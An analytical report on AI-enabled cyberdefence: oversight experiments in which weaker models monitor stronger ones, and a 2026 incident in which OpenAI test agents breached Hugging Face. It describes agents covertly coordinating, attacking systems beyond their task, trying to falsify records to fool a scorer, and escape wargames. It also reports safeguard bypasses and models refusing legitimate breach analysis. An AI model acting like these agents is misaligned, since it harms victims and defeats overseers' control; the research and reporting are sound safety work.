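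Other errors make the gaps look larger than they are. AISI didn't adapt its test set-up to get the best results from open-weight models, so it probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. Benchmarks may also exaggerate what the leading models can do at work. When Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own staff to six models, including the two that top the ECI, Hong found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If neither model can do a job well enough, a gap between their scores may make little difference to that job.

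### Capable but not trusted

None of these figures measures whether a model is trustworthy. Wang and colleagues note that a higher score on ExploitGym means a model is more capable of attacks, not that it is better or safer. A company could lead every index with a misaligned AI.

OpenAI's recent models show that capability and alignment can change separately. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it doesn't have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, while its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. About two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more capable still, but which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought was "pretty misaligned". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s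 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model drifts away from what users asked for and aims at whatever an AI grader would reward.

One developer's test and one critic's impressions don't establish which of these models is trustworthy. But if defenders decided they could trust neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, and their best trusted model was Gemini 4 Argon, they would be about 8 ECI points behind. That is almost seven months of progress at the average rate, although Argon was only weeks older than the other two.

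Defenders can run open-weight models on their own machines and study their parameters, and the developer can't later alter or withdraw those copies. An index doesn't measure these advantages, but defenders might prefer such a model to a stronger one that they can't inspect. However, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, so attackers can use it as freely as defenders can. Also, if defenders studied a model for a year before relying on it, the frontier would advance another 14 points at the recent rate, which is more than the measured gap between open-weight and closed models.

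## What experiments show about weaker AIs overseeing stronger ones

Researchers have tried to measure how often defenders' AI would catch a more capable one that was working against them. Defenders can't work this out from a gap of 8 points on an index, so researchers use oversight games, in which a weaker model tries to catch or stop a stronger one. The games partly test the relative view. If that view is right, overseers should succeed less often as the gap widens, and the same gap should be about equally dangerous whether both AIs are weak or strong.

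### Elo ratings

The most systematic of these studies measures the gap in Elo ratings, the chess system that Kokotajlo applied to the military strength of states. The stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

At a gap of 400 Elo points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which leaves 9% for the weaker player. The weaker player's expected score is 36% at a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200 and 1% at 800.

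### Four oversight games

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to the version of GPT-4o then in ChatGPT. It measured general capability by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Nearly every model played both sides of four games, which gave it one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent.

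In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program and the overseer has to decide whether the program has one. Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company, where one model tries to escape, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates the story and decides who won.

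Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general capability, then used them to estimate how often overseers would succeed against an opponent 400 points above them:

| Game | What happens as models become more capable | Overseers' estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
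| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

Overseers succeed most often in Debate, but their 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins.

The three lower estimates are close to the 9% that the Elo formula gives for a 400-point gap. This is largely a coincidence, because the 400 points measure general capability, and one point of general capability can correspond to more or less than one point of skill at a particular game.

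The estimates are also extrapolations, because the most and least capable models were only 274 points apart and no pair had a gap of 400. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10% therefore depends on the fitted lines staying straight well beyond the tested range. The more capable opponents also did better only because more of their hidden faults worked. Overseers caught working faults about equally often, whoever had written them.

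### When the same gap becomes more dangerous

The fitted lines can also separate the relative view from the absolute one. Let *D* be the overseer's general rating and *M* its opponent's. Suppose that each general point is worth *u* points of game skill to overseers and *v* points to opponents, and that the opponent has a head start of *b* points, which is negative if the game favours overseers. Then

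opponent's advantage = *b* + *v* × (*M* − *D*) + (*v* − *u*) × *D*

The middle term is the effect of the lead. The last term depends on the overseer's capability and disappears if *u* and *v* are equal, in which case only the lead matters.

If opponents gain two points of game skill for each general point and overseers gain one, a constant lead becomes more dangerous as both AIs improve. Each time both improve by 100 general points, the opponent's advantage in the game grows by 100 points. If the overseer began with an even chance of winning, its chance would fall to 36%, then to 24%. Backdoor Code follows this pattern, as the absolute view would predict. In the other three games, overseers gain faster than opponents, so a constant lead should become less dangerous as both sides improve.

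Engels and colleagues expect each trend to flatten at both very low and very high capability. Small improvements don't help a model that is too weak to play the game at all, or one that already plays as well as possible. Both plateaus appeared in a simple counting game, where players take turns adding between one and four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) found what looks like the lower plateau in a more realistic task, in which one model questions another over several rounds before accepting or rejecting its answer. The questioning model did well on graduate-level chemistry and physics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge, its verdicts were close to chance because it didn't know enough about the subjects. If the defenders' trusted AI is on this plateau, they could narrow the misaligned AI's capability lead and still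 be no safer.

The upper plateau is more encouraging, because an opponent that has reached it gains no advantage in the task by improving further, however large its lead in general capability. Defenders would still need an AI good enough to match the opponent at that task.

### Chains of overseers

A trusted AI that is too far behind to oversee the newest model might still be able to oversee one slightly more capable than itself. That model could then oversee the next, and so on up to the frontier. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. If it worked, it would shrink the lead, because every model that passed its overseer's checks would become a trusted AI.

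Each extra step makes the gaps smaller but adds another chance to fail. In the simplest case, where *u* and *v* are both 1, let *G* be the whole gap, *n* the number of steps and *c* the overseer's advantage when both sides are equally capable. The chance that every step succeeds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *c*)/400))]^*n*

Suppose the gap is 800 points and the game gives overseers an advantage of 400:

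| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Success is more than three times as likely with four steps as with one. But if the game gives overseers no advantage, adding steps lowers the chance of success, from 1% with one step to 0.8% with two and 0.3% with four. Engels and colleagues proved that when a game strongly favours overseers, the best chain has about one step for every 174 points.

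*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* already bases its estimates for a 400-point gap on the best number of oversight steps, so chains of overseers can't improve on them. A post of the same name adds that success falls almost to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where judges can always guess.

The formula assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the four steps in the table always succeeded or failed together, the chain would have a 76% chance of succeeding instead of 33%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a similar problem in safety research, where people can combine correct findings into a wrong overall assessment if they misjudge how the uncertainties in those findings are related.

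Winning a game also doesn't make the losing model trustworthy. A real chain of oversight needs to turn each success into a better-behaved model, for example by training the model on the overseer's verdicts, and the games included no training. The process might also have to work again for each new generation of models. If it had a 90% chance of working for each generation, any failure was permanent, and three generations arrived each year, people would have about an even chance of keeping control for a little over two years.

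AI companies don't seem to rely on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using them in production.

### Experiments with newer models

Models have improved much since Engels and colleagues ran their games, but the rating they used now shows little of the improvement at the top. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, rated Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,502 and the much older Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503, although they are 19 points apart on the ECI. Even a small Mistral model from January 2025 was only 232 points below Claude Fable 5 in Arena's comparison of models by price. A 400-point gap would therefore be very large by today's standards, and a capability gap that matters for hacking might not show up in the ratings at all.

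In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and checked one another's solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the weak Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the mistakes that remain are harder to find even when, as here, the solver isn't trying to deceive anyone.

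Improving the checker made little difference once the work was difficult enough. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o was little more useful than a checker with 7 billion parameters. These results are some evidence for the absolute view.

Weaker judges can do better if a strong model helps them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one copy of a strong model propose a solution and another copy criticise it, then asked a weaker model whether the solution was right. Criticism improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, but the size of the capability gap didn't explain which pairings improved. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet its verdicts improved greatly with the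 larger model's criticism. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B was much closer to its stronger partner, scoring 59% to the partner's 68%, and its verdicts didn't improve.

Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by the judge gpt-oss-20B and found that it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

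The best method can also depend on how much weaker the judge is than the models it oversees. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two strong models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating. This helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made two stronger groups about 3% worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a deliberately weakened judge could nearly match the accuracy reached with a normal one if the first model was allowed to answer its critic. The extra turn didn't help when the judge was normal.

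These results complicate the relative view, because the task and the method of oversight seem to matter at least as much as the capability gap. Defenders may not need a trusted AI as capable as the misaligned one if they can use a copy of the misaligned AI as its critic. But the critic has to be willing to expose the other copy, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

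People can benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. The share who chose the correct claim rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single AI adviser arguing for one side brought no improvement. Among AI judges given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%.

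### From single contests to real defences

Most of these experiments give one overseer one chance to judge one piece of work. Real defenders can use many overseers at once, though adding more may not help much by itself. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, giving more weight to confident voters, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges drawn from different models from 58% to 64%, but did not help seven copies of the same model.

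Laws and preparation can also change how many times each side has to win. Suppose a misaligned AI needs to hide 20 faults in code for its plan, and its owners will switch it off the first time they catch one. If an overseer has an independent 10% chance of catching each fault, the AI has only a 12% chance of hiding all 20. But if a single undetected fault is enough for a takeover, even an overseer with a 90% chance of catching each one has only a 12% chance of catching all 20. Defenders with a weaker AI could therefore gain a lot by splitting up access to important systems, so that an attacker has to get past them many times, and by making sure that one discovery is enough to stop it.

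## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI acting against its developer's wishes broke into Hugging Face, which had to defend itself with weaker AI. Unlike in oversight games, researchers had not chosen the players or set the rules. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 software flaws that agents have to turn into working attacks. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model, which the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both models ran without many of the safeguards that customers' models have, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do.

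### What the agents wanted

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Those two counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research staff.

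The agents already knew how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved the agents' scores.

Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined anyway to help the others. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The attack was misaligned behaviour in the ordinary sense, since OpenAI did not intend or want it, but the goal behind it was very narrow.

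### Two companies, two responses

Hugging Face and OpenAI were both defenders, because the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems too:

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | A team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | | Staff trace a security alert to the test and decide not to stop it |
| 5–7 July | | Takes compromised software offline, adds protections and resumes testing |
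| 11 July | Agents get into its systems | |
| 13 July | Cuts off their access | |
| 16 July | Discloses the break-in | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | | Investigates an alert about its own systems |
| 20 July | Tells OpenAI it has already replaced some of the stolen credentials | Realises that its own models were probably responsible |
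| 21 July | | Discloses its role |

The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and they rebuilt their access whenever the defenders closed off a route, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. In less than 13 hours, they went from running their first command on one machine to having administrator-level control over several groups of servers.

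Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate real threats from daily noise, flagged the break-in by connecting several suspicious signals. It could have done so sooner. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several security tools had raised alerts, but nobody prioritized them highly enough or connected them while the attack was developing. Much of the attack happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches staff within minutes on any day.

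OpenAI took longer, although it had better models and had seen warning signs since May. It discovered that the agents were its own nine days after they first entered Hugging Face and seven days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the alert that started its investigation came three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure and concerned OpenAI's own network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster.

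OpenAI already used AIs to check the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for misbehaviour, but it didn't use them on these tests. It now says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying the incident. Still, OpenAI's main problem was that it didn't monitor these tests with the AIs it had, and a more capable monitor wouldn't have helped if it had also gone unused.

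### Refused by the best models

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's analysts had to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they first used Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The analysts had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

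So the analysts switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines, which meant they didn't have to send the attack data or the stolen passwords outside the company. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the analysts recovered after decoding the traffic. With GLM-5.2's help, they did in hours what would usually have taken days.

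Other people had similar trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused a software team's security requests. Willison couldn't even get Fable 5 to proofread his article about the break-in, and had to use a less capable model.

Switching to an open-weight model is also harder for a small company. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so a company without powerful computers might have to use a smaller and weaker model. A company that first tries a model during an attack has also had little chance to test it. Hugging Face and the security training organisation SANS both advise defenders to choose and vet a model in advance.

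The guardrails behind the refusals also make it harder for criminals to use the strongest models, so the refusals don't prove that the guardrails do more harm than good. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that the most capable models had probably helped cybersecurity overall until then, because access restrictions meant that people used them mainly to find and fix flaws.

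### How far behind Hugging Face was

The size of the lead depends on which AI one compares with the attacker. Nobody has published an ECI score for the research model, so let *x* be the number of months it was ahead of the best models on sale. *x* was probably small. OpenAI first called the model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and later described it as comparable in scale. Sol agents also repeated part of the break-in.

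GLM-5.2 was much further behind. Like AISI, the security-testing company Irregular put its hacking ability between that of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Epoch AI. By mid-July, those models were about eight and five months old. If *x* was two months, which is only a guess, the leads were:

| Compared with | Example | Attacker's lead | If *x* is 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other model in existence | Perhaps an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic | Between 0 and *x* | 0–2 months |
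| Best model on sale | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | *x* | 2 months |
| Model the defenders could use | GLM-5.2 | *x* + 5 to 8 months | 7–10 months |

The first row assumes that the attacker was at least as good as any other model, which may be wrong.

Access rules account for the whole difference between the last two rows. Hugging Face could pay for Claude Fable 5 and had tried to use it, but its guardrails made it almost useless for this task. The defenders' loss of capability then depended on how good GLM-5.2 was. If the best open-weight model had been a year behind, the same refusals would have set them back by a year.

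A lag of a few months mattered because hacking ability was improving quickly. The best model in ExploitGym's published results from May produced 157 working attacks. By July, OpenAI's models had together found correct answers to 700 of the 898 tasks. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the second covers many attempts by several models, and some of the answers may have come from cheating.

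After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security teams and began helping it use OpenAI's models to improve its defences. This access removed most of the gap of five to eight months for work that the programme allows, without any AI becoming more capable.

### What a late win is worth

Hugging Face shut out a stronger attacker while using AI that was probably more than half a year behind it. This is encouraging for defenders and fits the idea that owning the machines can partly make up for having weaker AI. The company didn't need to be better at hacking than the agents to disconnect them, replace the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected servers.

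But GLM-5.2 deserves only part of the credit. The analysts used it to study the attack records after another AI system had flagged the attack. The attack was also already slowing. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July many of the agents' test runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and that the agents had learned little about the scoring. The number of actions Hugging Face recovered fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on the day it cut the agents off.

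By then, the agents had already accessed five customer datasets that seem to have contained material for ExploitGym and a related test, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

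An AI that wanted to cause damage could have done far more. The agents had administrator-level control for over a day before the company shut them out, and they used it cautiously. One of the Hugging Face staff who investigated told Forlini that whenever the agents gave the company's cloud systems a destructive command, they used a form that only simulated the result. A response that took two days would have been too late against an attacker that needed only 13 hours to do as much damage as it could, however good the model that analysed the logs afterwards.

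An AI seeking power would probably also have been harder to notice. OpenAI's agents were so active in early July that they crashed the software they used to exchange messages. They tried to falsify records of their own actions, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. A patient attacker might have kept quiet until it had copied itself to computers that OpenAI couldn't switch off. These agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and OpenAI began stopping the tests within a day of the alert on 19 July.

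The missing safeguards also make the incident a poor guide to how often released models would attack computer systems outside their task. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally runs with could make a model over 100 times less likely to do so. But those safeguards wouldn't protect Hugging Face against somebody who had removed them.

A stronger AI would probably have helped Hugging Face most before the attack. The agents used at least three previously unknown flaws in the two companies' systems, and a defender with an equally capable model might have found the ones in its own code first. But some of the weaknesses were ordinary. According to noze, one of the biggest steps in the break-in came from a shared account that somebody had mistakenly given far too many permissions. An older model or a careful employee could have found that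 mistake.

### Whether people could have foreseen it

In an article published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that nobody should have been surprised that the models could carry out such an attack, even if the details were hard to predict. Several independent tests had already shown that leading models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them. In AISI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a whole company network, a task that AISI estimated would take human experts several working days.

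These results were themselves a jump, since Sol, like Mythos, was far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

The models' decision to attack was harder to predict. AISI had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible security task and tried to get into the testing system. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, AISI also found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests, in 8% to 14% of runs. About half of Sol's attempts to cheat involved attacking a system other than the intended target.

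*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a post by one of the outside investigators, nevertheless describes the incident as a major warning shot and possibly the last. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI, which was writing about what the models could do and did so weeks before OpenAI revealed how hundreds of agents had organised themselves. OpenAI had less reason to be surprised than either, because its staff had already traced agents' use of the message board to an ExploitGym test on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

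## Giving defenders the strongest models first

When OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for security teams, Hugging Face's defenders gained the equivalent of months of AI progress through access alone. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this approach *differential access*, shaping who can use AI with advanced hacking skills so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It warns that denying such AI to all defenders can create an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become increasingly vulnerable to attackers who already use similar AI.

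On the relative view, such policies are attractive because they give defenders a more capable AI without making a misaligned AI any stronger. But they work only if the AI is trustworthy and defenders use it to build defences.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to companies whose software much of the world depends on, instead of selling it to everybody. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

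Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected models with similar hacking skills to spread before long. By the time of the announcement, Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found another flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

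Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

In June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

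A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Anybody could use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards passed suspicious requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 (The Hacker News, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 answered requests about hacking, but only vetted defenders could use it. Anthropic kept this division when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

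The partners therefore had a model of this class to themselves for nine weeks. Their head start in hacking lasted longer, until the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos's level in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Only three months before GLM-5.3 did so, Anthropic had predicted that rivals would need at least six months.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

A head start does little good if defenders spend it compiling lists of flaws. Anthropic also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Its figures for May show how few of the serious flaws had reached the last stage:

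| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| The checkers agreed they were real | 1,587 |
| The checkers agreed they were serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported serious flaws to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

It was still early, and Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow. But some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so a team that could work on only one at a time would fix about ten during a five-month head start.

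The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record again in November. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

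These figures probably understate the project's success. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared the audit with Anthropic's own data, accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism but notes that the record covers only open-source software. If Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw in its own products, the record doesn't include the fix. The whole project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), so outsiders can't check most of its results.

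Companies also fix their own code faster than volunteers do. In three weeks, business customers used the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. A slightly less capable AI may therefore protect people better than the strongest one if somebody has the time and authority to fix the flaws it finds. In August, Anthropic set up a fund that gives $35 million in credits to organisations helping open-source projects with repairs.

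Open-source developers often publish a fix before users receive the update, and the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes to Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Defenders who use their head start to find and fix thousands of flaws therefore also need to deliver the updates quickly.

### Exemptions for verified defenders

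Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made them block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. This makes sense against human criminals, who have to send their requests through the classifiers. But a misaligned AI that has escaped with its own parameters doesn't have to go through them, so against it the safeguards weaken only the defenders.

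Developers can reduce this handicap by exempting people whose identity and work they have checked. OpenAI did this on a large scale sooner than Anthropic. In April, OpenAI opened a security version of GPT-5.4 to thousands of developers while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to about 50 organisations, according to Neowin. On ExploitGym, Mythos produced almost three times as many working attacks as the ordinary GPT-5.4, so OpenAI was giving a considerably weaker model to many more defenders.

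In May, OpenAI extended its programme to GPT-5.5, which came much closer to Mythos on that test. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published software flaw to illustrate the levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack that exploits the flaw. A verified defender can get the attack and use it to test a repair. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, will also try the attack on a live system that the defender has permission to test. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

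Anthropic had a simpler system of exemptions for its less powerful models, and in October it introduced three levels that include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these conditions:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
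| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on power grids or payment systems | Organisations | 25 | None |

Defense Access covers the kind of work that Claude models refused to do for Hugging Face. But the agents in that break-in took control of several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, so a company that applied after noticing an attack could easily get its answer too late. Applicants also need certain security measures in place, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work. A defender would therefore need to apply and try out the model well before an emergency.

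Another option is to give people the results of a model's work without letting them instruct it. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 search their code and suggest repairs, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. This approach could reach far more defenders than individual vetting, but only for tasks that someone has already built a tool for. A company facing an unfamiliar kind of attack might need to ask questions that the tool doesn't allow.

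Exemptions also give developers a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos. A developer that earns money from restricted access may be slow to widen it, and can withdraw it from a defender who depends on it.

### Models that defenders control

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a defender who has already downloaded it. After the Hugging Face break-in, NVIDIA and more than 100 other companies and organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for cyberdefence. They argue in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers, so that a refusal or failure at one supplier doesn't leave everybody exposed.

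Days earlier, many of the same companies had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. The Trump administration had reportedly been considering a ban on leading Chinese open-weight models. By early August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need "models with comparable capabilities", which is close to the relative view. They also argue that more people can find a model's faults if they can examine it themselves.

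The signatories admit that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this problem more weight in the company's reply. He opposed a ban but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was again biology, where he thought a defence would take years even in the best case.

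Both sides also have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Perrigo (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the industry's biggest disagreement is over whether open AI is a threat or a salvation.

Whether open-weight models help defenders depends partly on who the attacker is. Suppose a misaligned AI at the frontier is attacking a hospital that can't use any closed model. A new open-weight model strengthens the hospital's defence but adds little to the attacker's abilities, because the attacker is already more capable. Open weights clearly help if what matters is the defender's capability relative to the attacker's, though at present they would still leave the hospital six to seven months behind the best released models at hacking.

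If the attacker is a person using the same open-weight model with its safeguards removed, neither side has a lead. By the earlier formula, *g* = *w* − *h*, defenders can tolerate an equally capable attacker only if *h* is no larger than *w*, meaning that attacks are at most slightly harder to block than to carry out. Hacking might meet this condition once defenders have repaired most of their software, but biology probably doesn't. This supports Amodei's concern about biology, but it isn't a good reason to withhold a model that is useful only for hacking.

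An open-weight model could also be misaligned itself. People could study its parameters for signs of misalignment, but if they found any, they couldn't recall the copies already in use. Amodei wants developers of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to test them for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. The alignment test matters most here, because releasing a model that fails it would add another misaligned AI without giving defenders one they can trust.

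Fable 5 also passes suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8, which makes it harder for open-weight developers to train on Fable 5's answers. This may delay criminals waiting for an open-weight equivalent, but it equally delays defenders who can't get approval for Mythos.

### Defenders left outside

Selective access strengthens the defenders who get it but leaves the others further behind than a general release would. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced hacking tools. About 200 organisations had them at the time, which is at most one in a thousand of those estimated to need them.

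Giving some defenders the strongest models also protects people who don't have access to them. When Microsoft fixes a security flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update is safer. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical new partner could affect more than 100 million people. But a fix to Windows doesn't help a hospital that has given the wrong employee access to its patient records. Each organisation needs a good AI of its own, or at least a careful administrator, to deal with mistakes of that kind.

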